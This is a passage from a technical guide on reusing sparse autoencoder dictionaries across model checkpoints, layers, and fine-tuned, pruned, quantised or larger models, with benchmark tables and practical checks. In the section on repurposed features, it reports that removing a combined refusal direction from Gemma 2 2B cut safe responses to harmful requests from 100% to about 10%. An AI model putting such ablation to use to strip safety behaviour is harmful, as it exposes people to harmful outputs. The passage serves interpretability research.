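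Andy Arditi's SAEs partly fill the gap for chat models. In November 2025 Neuronpedia added them for seven layers each of the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and also for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss latents come with two sets of example passages, one from chats and one from other text. Decode Research offers SAEs for Olmo 3 7B at layers 4 and 16, among others.

Individual researchers have also published suites, some of which cover layers that the better-known releases skip. *gemma-loupe* (Shaw, 2026) provides SAEs with 49,152 latents for all 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B. *60 Layers of Interpretability* (Kruger) provides SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, for which Neuronpedia shows an SAE at layer 30. Kruger's SAEs have 43,008 latents each, but only 50 per layer, or about one in 860, have labels.

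The quality of these suites varies, and their creators have not always tested whether the latents are interpretable. The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* has one SAE for each of the model's 30 layers, and these explain 95% of the variance on average. But its creator calls it "not a proven set of interpretable features", because nobody has scored its labels, tried steering with it or measured its effect on the model's predictions.

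A few public dictionaries exist for models that also accept images, but they mostly cover text. OX-PIXL's *MMDiff* contains SAEs for the language layers of PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-MORE, which answer questions about pictures. These SAEs were trained without the positions that hold image data. Shaw's suite for Gemma 4 E2B likewise leaves out the model's vision and audio layers.

### Gaps and delays

No suite in the table covers a closed model. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-4, but outsiders can't obtain GPT-4's activations, so they couldn't use the SAE even with its weights.

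Public SAEs also cover few layers of large open models. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B covers one of 80 layers, and qresearch's *SAEs* include one layer of a 70B reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Llama. A researcher with either dictionary can inspect and steer the model at that layer but can't trace how a concept develops across layers. Gemma 2 27B has SAEs at only three of its 46 layers, although its developer published two full suites for smaller or newer models.

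Most people use chat versions of models, but until recently the large SAE suites mostly covered base models. Llama Scope has no SAEs for chat models. The original Gemma Scope has six for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 260 for the base version, and Qwen-Scope covers seven models, only one of which is a chat model. In Gemma Scope 2, by contrast, every SAE for a base model has a counterpart that was trained further on the chat model, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

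The delay between a model and its dictionary ranges from weeks to most of a year:

- **Llama 3.3 70B:** Meta released the model on 6 December 2024, and Goodfire published its SAE on 10 January 2025, five weeks later.
- **Olmo 3 32B:** Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, wrote about the new model on 22 November 2025. Neuronpedia dates its SAE to May 2026, about six months later.
- **Gemma 3:** Google published the first models in March 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December, about nine months later.

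The two single-layer SAEs came out sooner than the full suite, which required storing about 110 petabytes of data. By the time a full suite is released, its model may no longer be the newest. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's latest suite still covered Gemma 3, although Gemma 4 was out and outside researchers had published SAEs for it. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it said that fundamental research on tools like SAEs was now a lower priority for the team.

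The labels may take even longer. In early 2026, Neuronpedia was still working on labels and example passages for some of the Gemma 3 models. Hosted tools can also disappear. Goodfire retired its SAE demo and API in February 2026. Downloading the weights and labels at the start is safer for a long project.

### Matching the checkpoint

A checkpoint is one exact set of model weights, and a model's name doesn't always make clear which checkpoint it refers to. Google uses the plain name for the base model and adds "-it" for the chat version. For its recent models, Qwen uses the plain name, such as "Qwen3.5-27B", for the chat version and adds "-Base" for the base model. Someone who applies one company's convention to the other's models will choose a dictionary for the wrong checkpoint.

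Even official documentation contains mistakes. The page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs for the 4B chat model describes one of its folders as belonging to the 270M base model. The page's sample code tries to load layer 12 from a folder that, according to McDougall and colleagues, contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The configuration file saved with each SAE is usually a better source than the documentation.

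When two checkpoints have activations of the same length, a mismatch between an SAE and a checkpoint shows only in the reconstruction. Tawfeek (2026, *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it*) applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 4 E4B to the chat version. The explained variance was −1,008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. The error at layer 7 was therefore about a thousand times that of always guessing the average activation.

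This is an extreme case. Base dictionaries often work reasonably well on chat versions, and then the mismatch may raise the FVU only slightly. Users can detect the mismatch by comparing the FVU with the developer's figure for the original checkpoint.

### Matching the site

"Layer 20" can refer to two different layers, because *Qwen-Scope* numbers the layers of Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 64, while SAELens numbers them from 0 to 63. Hugging Face's Transformers library adds another offset. It returns the activations of all layers in one list whose first entry is the token embeddings, so the output of layer L is entry L + 1 when both are counted from 0. *olmo 3 7b think saes*, a set of dictionaries for a reasoning model, explains this offset to users.

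Running an SAE on activations from an adjacent layer by mistake may be hard to notice, because neighbouring layers share much of their content. One test is to run the SAE on the intended layer and on the layers either side of it. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) should be lowest at the layer the SAE was trained on.

Different sites within a layer can also have activations of the same length. The *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* reads the layer 16 MLP output, which has 4,096 numbers, the same number as the residual stream. Running this SAE on the residual stream produces no error message, but the FVU should be far above normal.

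The exact point where the developer recorded MLP or attention activations also matters. McDougall and colleagues take the MLP output after the RMSNorm that Gemma 3 applies to it. For attention, they join the outputs of the individual heads before the last matrix mixes them. A script that records the MLP output before this norm gets activations with a different scale, and dividing by a single number doesn't fully correct this because the norm also has a learned weight for each coordinate.

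### Matching the normalisation

To use the same training settings at every layer and site, McDougall and colleagues divide all activations at a site by a constant c, chosen so that their average squared length is 1. With this step written out, the SAE computes

f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc x / c + b_enc)

x̂ = c (W_dec f + b_dec)

where θ is the list of thresholds. After training, they rescale the SAE so that users don't need to know c. Multiplying a score and its threshold by the same positive number doesn't change whether the latent fires, so the following version gives the same reconstruction:

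f′ = JumpReLU_cθ(W_enc x + c b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f′ + c b_dec

Rescaling changes only the thresholds and offsets, and it makes each latent's value c times larger. The rescaled SAE takes raw activations, so the user should not divide them by c first. If the developer has not rescaled the SAE, the user has to divide the activations by c before encoding and multiply the output by c after decoding.

If the activations are on the wrong scale, an SAE with thresholds fires far too many latents or almost none, so the measured L0 is far from the published value. A TopK SAE's L0 stays at K at any scale, so the problem shows up only in the FVU. If multiplying all activations by one constant brings the FVU and L0 back to their published values, the scale was wrong.

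SAEs also differ in how they handle the decoder's offset, b_dec. Some subtract it from the activation before encoding. McDougall and colleagues fold this step into the encoder's offset after training, while Tawfeek's SAEs still need the subtraction. SAELens reads both settings from the configuration file, but anyone who writes their own loading code has to handle them.

### Handling the first token

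Many models use a special marker at the start of every text, and its activation is often very different from those of other tokens. Developers deal with this in different ways. Shaw masked the marker during training. The Qwen team removed extremely large activations, which occurred most often at the first token of Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. Tawfeek kept the marker in the model's input but excluded its activation and those of other special tokens from training and testing.

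The input should generally include the marker if the developer's inputs did, because later tokens can attend to it and their activations will change without it. The marker's own activation should be excluded from the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and from any search for important latents, unless the SAE was trained on such activations. If it is included by mistake, a few positions usually account for most of the squared error, while the error on other tokens looks normal.

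Ordinary tokens can also cause such outliers. Tawfeek describes an earlier test of the Gemma 4 E4B base SAEs on their own model, where explained variance was between 0.87 and 0.89 on seven short texts totalling about 50 tokens. On about 262,000 tokens from longer passages, it was only 0.19 at layer 7, 0.75 at layer 21 and 0.79 at layer 35, even without special tokens. The worst 0.1% of tokens caused 88% of the squared error at layer 7 and more than half at the other two layers. Without them, explained variance was about 0.90 at all three layers. These tokens didn't have unusually large activations, so a filter based on size would have missed them. It is therefore worth checking the error for each token before rejecting a dictionary over its average.

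The same check distinguished this problem from the checkpoint mismatch, because explained variance on the chat model stayed far below zero no matter which tokens Tawfeek excluded.

### Choosing a width and L0

Once the checkpoint and site match, there may still be a dozen dictionaries to choose from. For Gemma Scope 2, Google recommends a width of 64K or 256K and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60, from the four layers with the most options. This is a sensible default for inspection and steering. Tracing requires a dictionary at every layer, and the compute needed rises quickly with width, so a width of 16K may be more practical.

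A wider dictionary can have separate latents for narrow concepts that a smaller one merges. It also spreads a broad concept over many latents, which makes it harder to find them all. Evidence on random seeds suggests that fewer of its latents would recur in a run with a different seed. It is reasonable to start with a medium width and move up only if no latent captures the concept being studied.

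L0 involves a similar compromise, because more active latents improve reconstruction but give a person more labels to read at every token. McDougall and colleagues found that raising L0 or width in dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B improved reconstruction without much effect on label scores. Having fewer labels to read is therefore a better reason to choose a low L0 than label quality.

### Measuring the error on one's own text

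Developers usually measure their SAEs on web text like the training data. For the 16K Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists a cross-entropy of 2.94 for the unmodified model, 3.05 with the SAE's reconstruction and 12.44 with the activations removed. The reconstruction thus adds 0.11 to the loss and recovers 9.39 of the 9.50 added by removing the activations, or 99%. These figures may not hold for medical notes, code or Finnish. Shaw, for instance, trained only on English web text and warns that the features may be worse for other languages.

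The FVU is easy to compute. One runs text through the model, records the activations at the right site, leaves out special tokens, and compares each activation with its reconstruction. Tawfeek's sample code does this in about 20 lines and needs only a few kilobytes of ordinary English. For those SAEs, the code should give an explained variance of roughly 0.8 and an L0 near 100. A few sentences are not enough text, as the seven short texts showed. Passages work best when they are about as long as those used in training, often around 1,000 tokens.

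Running the test on both ordinary web text and the text of interest helps to locate a problem. If the FVU is much higher than the published figure on both, something is probably wrong with the checkpoint, site, scale or token handling. If it is high only on the text of interest, the setup is fine but the dictionary lacks features for that material. No single FVU threshold suits every purpose, but a dictionary with an FVU above 1 is unusable as it stands.

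### Testing labels by hand

A low FVU doesn't show that the labels are right. Before relying on a latent, a researcher should test it on new passages, including some that use similar words for a different concept. A latent labelled "trade tariffs" should fire on a sentence about import duties on steel that never uses the word "tariff", and should not fire on one about mobile phone tariffs. Testing ten or so latents is enough to get an impression of the dictionary, but any latent that supports a conclusion needs its own test. If the researcher plans to steer with a latent, the test should include amplifying it and reading what the model writes.

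Neuronpedia lets researchers run such passages through some models in the browser. For others, including Gemma 4 31B, it offered only stored examples when it added the SAEs, so researchers need enough hardware to run the model themselves.

When no label fits, users can search for a latent with examples. The Qwen team describes a method that averages each latent's value separately over passages with the property of interest and passages without it, then ranks the latents by the difference. In a simpler case, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. A latent found by comparing two sets of passages still needs testing on new ones, because the sets may also differ in length, topic or style.

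## Using a dictionary on a fine-tuned or compressed version of its model

Fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation change a trained model's weights by a limited amount, so the altered model usually keeps the original's coordinates. Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to rotate the residual stream, because a rotation would not improve the model's predictions. A dictionary is therefore easiest to reuse on an altered version of the model it was trained on. One exception is SliceGPT, which compresses a model by rotating its residual stream and then removing some of the coordinates, so an old dictionary won't work on the compressed model unless the activations are mapped back to the original coordinates.

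A fine-tuned or compressed model inherits its parent's activation coordinates, which removes one obstacle to reusing the parent's dictionary. But its activations may still differ in size from the parent's, and it may use old features in new contexts or have features the parent lacked.

### From base model to chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, 2024) trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral 7B and another on the chat version. Both SAEs had about 131,000 latents and used activations from the same middle layer. The researchers then ran each SAE on both models, using ordinary web text.

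| SAE trained on | Model tested | L0 | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68% | 0.12 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 61% | 0.10 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69% | 0.08 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 53% | 0.28 |

On the chat model, the base model's SAE added barely more loss than the SAE trained for the chat model. It fit somewhat worse, though: it used more latents but explained less of the variance.

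These figures exclude the roughly 0.2% of activations that are extremely large, mostly at the start marker and at line breaks. With those included, the base SAE explained only 32% of the chat model's variance. Transfer failed outright on the chat version of first-generation Gemma 2B, where explained variance was about −15 even without the outliers. That model's base and chat weights differ far more than usual. Tawfeek's failed transfer on Gemma 4 E4B suggests that newer models can fail too.

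To fix the outliers, Kissane and colleagues trained the base SAE on another 5 million tokens, using activations from the chat model. An SAE trained from scratch used 800 million. They kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty. With outliers included, explained variance rose from 32% to 65%, close to the chat SAE's 69%, and L0 fell from 170 to 86. This was their first attempt on Mistral, and they had not tuned the settings.

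McDougall and colleagues also trained the SAEs for Gemma Scope 2's chat models by starting from the finished base SAEs and fine-tuning them on the chat models' own answers to prompts from two public datasets. Training converged faster this way, and researchers can compare the resulting latents directly with those of the base SAE. This makes it easier to see what fine-tuning changed in the model, since two SAEs trained from different random seeds would differ in many latents even if the model had not changed.

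SAEs trained on a base model seem to transfer least well to its fine-tuned version at the last layer. *Llama Scope* tested its base SAEs on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4,000 conversations and found no significant loss of quality except at the final layer. At layer 15, the reconstruction added 0.162 to the base model's loss and 0.090 to the chat model's. The smaller increase doesn't prove a better fit, because predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to small errors. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Dream 7B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Base SAEs transferred to its instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning changes which words the model chooses, and the last layer is closest to that choice.

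*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a Qwen-Scope SAE trained on the base model to the chat version of Qwen3 1.7B. At the last layer, the one it was trained on, the SAE explained only 0.50 of the variance on prompts that the model had refused or answered wrongly. An earlier check gave 0.82, but it used a layer four blocks too early. Because a dictionary can score better at the wrong layer of an altered model, it is safer to confirm the layer on the parent model first.

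When an SAE trained on a base model is used on the chat version, much of the loss in quality comes from the change in text rather than the change in model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by training SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Moving from web text to chat text raised the FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base to the chat model raised it by another 2–3%. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any loss, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

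### Repurposed and missing features

A base model's dictionary can reconstruct a chat model's activations well even though its latents fire in different situations in the two models. Galichin and colleagues compared base and chat activations for the same tokens and selected the 13–17% that pointed in clearly different directions. Even on these tokens, the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. But only 10–50% of the latents active in either model on such a token were active in both. The team describes this as feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active.

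Refusal is their main example. In Gemma 2 2B, they looked for latents that fired more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 latents were the same in both. When they combined the 64 latents found in the chat model into one direction and removed it, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Doing the same with the 64 found in the base model only reduced it to about 70%.

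A label based on passages from the base model may also fail to describe when the latent fires in the chat model, so any latent that matters needs to be tested again on the altered model.

The experiment doesn't rule out new features. Even the best combination of the 64 latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the directly measured refusal direction, which leaves about 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning introduces many of the behaviours researchers care about. They study these with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models.

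Reconstruction scores reveal missing features poorly because they average over all tokens. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a feature to the two-number model from the first section, and that it produces the activation (4, −3). The old dictionary's scores are 4 for d1, −3 for d2 and 0 for d3, so only d1 fires and the decoder returns (4, 0). The user sees d1's label, which is wrong, and the reconstruction misses 9 of the 25 units of squared length. But if this happens on one token in 1,000, the FVU rises only from 0.070 to 0.071.

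*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) trained two SAEs on the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, one with web text and one with chat text. On chat text, the web-text SAE recovered 95.1% of cross-entropy and the chat-text SAE 96.2%, but it took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat-text SAE did. Harmful requests are rare on the web, so the web-text SAE probably had no latent devoted to them.

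The same study found that an SAE trained on the base model with chat text captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. The study tested only one small model with one SAE per condition, but the work on feature drift also found that the text mattered more than the checkpoint. Anyone fine-tuning a dictionary for a chat model should therefore use chats, ideally with answers from the model itself.

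A dictionary with better reconstruction can still be less useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had lower FVU and L0 on average than those trained on base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

### Pruned models

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller or faster. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, and removes the weights with the smallest products in each row of a weight matrix. For example, a weight of 0.1 with inputs around 50 contributes about 5, while a weight of 1 with inputs around 0.5 contributes about 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.1 first, while Wanda would remove the weight of 1 first.

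Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied Google's SAEs to pruned versions of two Gemma models at layer 12, without retraining the models or the SAEs. The table also gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing between 100 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Pruning | Perplexity | FVU | L0 |
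|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 20% | 94 | 0.015 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 333 | 0.024 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | Over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 2,359 | 0.369 | 52.9 |
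| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 303,290 | 0.533 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 489 | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 904 | 0.373 | 111.9 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned with Wanda to up to 50% sparsity. Their results for Gemma 3 1B only partly support this. At 50% sparsity, the SAE still explains 97.6% of the variance in the activations (an FVU of 0.024), but the perplexity shows that the model can no longer predict text.

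The very low FVU in Gemma 3 is also suspect. The same team trained its own SAEs at that layer after rescaling every coordinate to the same variance. These left 37% of the variance unexplained with 64 active latents, while Google's left 1% with about 11. Short training may explain part of the gap, but a likely reason for the rest is massive activations, which inflate explained variance. L0 fell from 11.4 to 4.5 after 50% magnitude pruning, which is a clearer sign of trouble than the FVU of 0.077, a value that would be excellent for most dictionaries.

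The best evidence for reuse in the table is Gemma 2 2B after 30% Wanda pruning, where perplexity, FVU and L0 all changed little. Even here, something seems wrong with the setup, because the unpruned model's reported perplexity is 410, while Neuronpedia's cross-entropy for the same model corresponds to about 19. The team suspects that its short passages of 256 tokens raised the perplexity, and a missing start marker could have a similar effect.

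In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned Gemma 2 2B by 50% with Wanda, which left it with a cross-entropy of about 3.1. Training a new SAE on the pruned model would have gained little over reusing the original. On the residual stream at layer 12, the new SAE explained 88.3% of the variance and the original explained 86.7%, but the original added less loss (0.11 compared with 0.17). Results on further tests from *SAEBench* were mixed. The new SAE was better at separating facts about cities, and the original was better at separating facts about Nobel laureates.

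Pruning 25% of the SAE's own weights left explained variance at 86.7%, and pruning 50% reduced it to 82.8%. This may reduce the storage the SAE needs, but it doesn't adapt the SAE to the pruned model, since the original SAE did just as well.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models to see which latents reappeared. After 30% Wanda pruning, 67% of latents in Gemma 3 1B and 79% in Gemma 2 2B had a match, and rare latents matched much more often than common ones. But when only the random seed changed, fewer than 4% matched. The comparison between pruned and unpruned models appears to have used the same seed for both SAEs, so many latents may match because they started with the same initial weights. Rare latents get fewer updates in training and would stay closest to those weights, which could explain why they matched more often.

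### Quantised models

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits, but this leaves every weight slightly inaccurate. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through full-precision and quantised copies of two models and applied the same SAE to both copies. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its values in the two copies had a correlation above 0.9.

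| Bits per weight | Gemma 2 2B, latents surviving | Pythia 70M, latents surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 98% |
| 7 | 81% | 86% |
| 6 | 51% | 62% |
| 5 | 28% | 38% |
| 4 | 12% | 15% |

A dictionary should be safe to reuse on an 8-bit version of its model. The 4-bit figures are worrying because many people run 4-bit models on their own computers. But Duan used the simplest method, which rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. Widely used methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the values more carefully and should do less damage, though that needs measuring for each model.

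The damage was mostly gradual. At 6 bits, no latent in Gemma 2 2B fell below a correlation of 0.5. At the same precision, 92% of latents in the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Perplexity was a poor indicator of the damage, since at 7 bits it improved by 5.6% while 19% of latents fell below the threshold.

A low correlation may reflect a real change in what the quantised model computes rather than a failure of the dictionary. In that case the dictionary is still usable, but findings from the full-precision model may not hold for the quantised one. This matters for safety checks, which researchers often run on the full-precision model even if users will get a compressed copy.

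A dictionary can also help locate the damage. In models with rounded activations, *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) replaces selected latent values with those from the full-precision model and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the predictions recover, the damage was in those latents. The method diagnoses the damage rather than repairing it, because it needs the full-precision model to supply the values.

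### Keep, fine-tune or retrain

The decision requires a few measurements on the parent and the altered model, using the same text for both.

1. Measure the altered model's own cross-entropy without the SAE. If the model no longer predicts text properly, there is little point in going on, unless the damage itself is what one wants to study.
2. Measure FVU, L0 and cross-entropy recovered on both models, with and without the start marker and other outliers.
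3. Keep the dictionary if the FVU has grown by less than half, L0 has changed by less than a quarter, and cross-entropy recovered has fallen by less than one percentage point.
4. Otherwise, fine-tune the dictionary on about 5 million tokens from the altered model and measure again. Retrain from scratch only if it still does much worse than it did on the parent.

The thresholds are rules of thumb, and a project that depends on weak or rare features may need stricter ones. Fine-tuning the dictionary takes so little compute that it makes sense to try it before retraining at almost any error level. If the FVU is above 1, though, the site and scale are worth checking first.

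After 20% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3 1B, the FVU is 1.4 times the parent's and L0 is 11% lower, so the dictionary passes on both. After 50% Wanda pruning, L0 is almost unchanged but the FVU has more than doubled, which would suggest fine-tuning the dictionary. After 50% magnitude pruning, the FVU is seven times the parent's and L0 has fallen by 61%, so even fine-tuning might not be enough. But both 50% models fail the first step anyway. The 30% Wanda model narrowly passes on FVU and L0, but its perplexity is 13 times the parent's, so only the 20% model is clearly worth interpreting.

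Borobia and colleagues didn't measure cross-entropy recovered, which would mean little for a ruined model. A perplexity of 34,020 is a cross-entropy of 10.4, and removing the activations from an intact Gemma 2 2B gives about 12.4. With such a narrow gap, small changes in loss would change the score a lot.

For Mistral 7B, the base SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1.2 times as high on the chat model as on the base model, and cross-entropy recovered is practically the same. But L0, the average number of active features per token, is a third higher, so under the rule the SAE needs fine-tuning, which also fixed the outliers.

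These figures don't measure whether a particular feature is missing. To test for refusal, one can collect harmful and harmless requests, average the altered model's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. Repeating this with the SAE's reconstructions gives a second direction. If the two have a low cosine similarity, the dictionary loses much of what separates the sets, even if its FVU is good. If they are similar but the difference is spread over dozens of latents, the dictionary contains the information but has no single latent to read or steer with. The same test works for any behaviour that two sets of prompts can capture.

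A dictionary that fails the general thresholds may still contain the latents a user needs. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that, although the SAE explained only half the variance in Qwen3 1.7B, intervening on the selected latents at the correct layer changed the outcome in all 30 test cases.

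## Sharing one dictionary between layers or between models

Unrelated models have different activation coordinates, unlike a model and its fine-tuned version, and the layers of a single model differ in scale and content. To use one dictionary for several layers or models, researchers either train it on activations from all of them or learn a map that converts one model's activations into another's. This rarely saves much training compute. The main benefits are that one set of labels can replace many and that a given latent should mean the same thing in every layer or model, which makes them easier to compare.

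### One SAE for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single TopK SAE on the residual stream after every layer of a model. Each layer's activation counts as a separate training example, so a 12-layer model produces 12 examples per token. The SAE is an ordinary one and receives no information about which layer an activation came from. Activations grow with depth, so the later layers would have dominated a plain squared-error loss. The team therefore standardised the activations and used the FVU as the training loss.

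On Pythia 70M, they compared the multi-layer SAE with separate SAEs for the first five of the model's six layers. Every SAE had 32,768 latents. The average FVU was 0.109 for the multi-layer SAE and 0.099 for the separate ones, and the average added loss was 0.39 and 0.37 respectively. An SAE trained on one layer had a much higher FVU on adjacent layers, between 0.30 and 0.47. One dictionary therefore replaced five with little loss of fidelity, and a researcher would have a fifth as many latents to label.

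The results were worse on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, where the reconstruction added 1.48 to the loss even after extra training. Google's SAE for layer 12 of the same model adds 0.11, though this comparison is rough because Lawson and colleagues averaged over all layers and allowed only 32 active latents. Training one SAE on all layers also takes about as much compute as training one per layer on the same tokens, because the number of activations is the same.

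Lawson and colleagues found that most latents were active at only one layer for a given token, and that the layer varied from token to token. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones, since the residual stream carries information forward. Over many tokens, the variance of a typical latent's activity across layers was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together. Within a single token, it was about 1–10% of that latent's overall variance.

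Few latents had nearly the same direction, so this isn't because the SAE learned a copy of every latent for each layer. The team also tried converting each layer's activations to the last layer's coordinates with a tuned lens, a linear map learned separately for each layer. On Pythia 70M this cut the added loss from 0.57 to 0.27, but it didn't clearly make latents active at more layers. Someone following a concept through a model therefore can't rely on one latent staying active, even in a dictionary that covers every layer.

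### Crosscoders

A multi-layer SAE treats a feature as the same at two layers only if it has the same direction at both. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, let the direction change. There is one set of latents, but each layer l has its own encoder and decoder. With a_l for the activation at layer l, the crosscoder computes

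f = ReLU(W_enc,1 a_1 + W_enc,2 a_2 + … + b_enc)

â_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent has a single value per token, which every decoder uses.

Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) at one layer and (0, 1) at the next, so a token produces the activations (5, 0) and (0, 5). A multi-layer SAE needs a different latent for each direction. A crosscoder can use one latent with the value 5, which writes (5, 0) at the first layer and (0, 5) at the second. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's value by the total length of its decoder directions, so writing to a layer increases the penalty. After training, the length of a latent's decoder direction at each layer therefore indicates where the feature is present.

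Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, which suggests that the separate SAEs learned many of the same features as one another. But at large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute to reach a given loss. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side. Their directions often changed a lot from layer to layer even while the latents remained strong, which may be why latents in the multi-layer SAE didn't stay active. The team described these results as preliminary and judged the latents' interpretability only informally.

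Computing a basic crosscoder's latents requires activations from every layer. In one variant, each latent reads from a single layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. This variant is better for tracing, but it needs three to four times as many latents to match the basic version.

The same equations work for two models instead of two layers. Researchers have mostly used crosscoders to compare closely related models, which split text into the same tokens. Minder and colleagues studied chat fine-tuning this way, and *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder with 16,384 latents for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies the method to snapshots of one model at different stages of training. The latents found in only one model should be the most informative in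 such comparisons, but Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that they tend to fire often and have several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

### Carrying an SAE to a larger model

When a smaller model in the same family already has an SAE, it is possible to convert that SAE's weights for the larger one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, run the same text through a small model A and a larger model B, and fit a linear map in each direction:

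x_A ≈ D x_B + d

x_B ≈ U x_A + u

The training loss covers the error of each map and the error of going from one model to the other and back. To apply A's SAE to an activation from B, one could convert the activation with D, run the SAE, and convert the result back with U. Because both maps are linear, apart from the offsets d and u, one can multiply them into the SAE's weights once and get an ordinary SAE for B:

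W_enc′ = W_enc D, b_enc′ = W_enc d + b_enc

W_dec′ = U W_dec, b_dec′ = U b_dec + u

The new SAE has the same latents as the old one, in the same order, but it can represent only as many dimensions as the small model has. Suppose B's activations have three numbers, A's have only the first two, and U fills in a zero for the third. Given (3, 4, 0), the toy SAE from the first section fires d3 at 5 and returns (3, 4, 0) exactly. Given (3, 4, 5), it still returns (3, 4, 0), so the squared error is 25, half of the input's squared length of 50.

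Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models. The table gives the SAE's error on its original model and its error on the larger model after conversion but before any further training.

| Small model | Larger model | FVU, small | FVU, larger | Added loss, small | Added loss, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
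| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

These errors are too high for most purposes, but the converted SAE is a good starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than training from random weights. Fitting the maps takes about 1% of the compute of a full SAE run. These estimates assume stored activations, so they leave out the compute needed to run the language models.

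The saving depends on already having the small model's SAE. Chen and colleagues estimate that training the SAE for Pythia 70M takes about two thirds as much compute as training the one for Pythia 160M, so training the small SAE only to convert it would use more compute than it saved.

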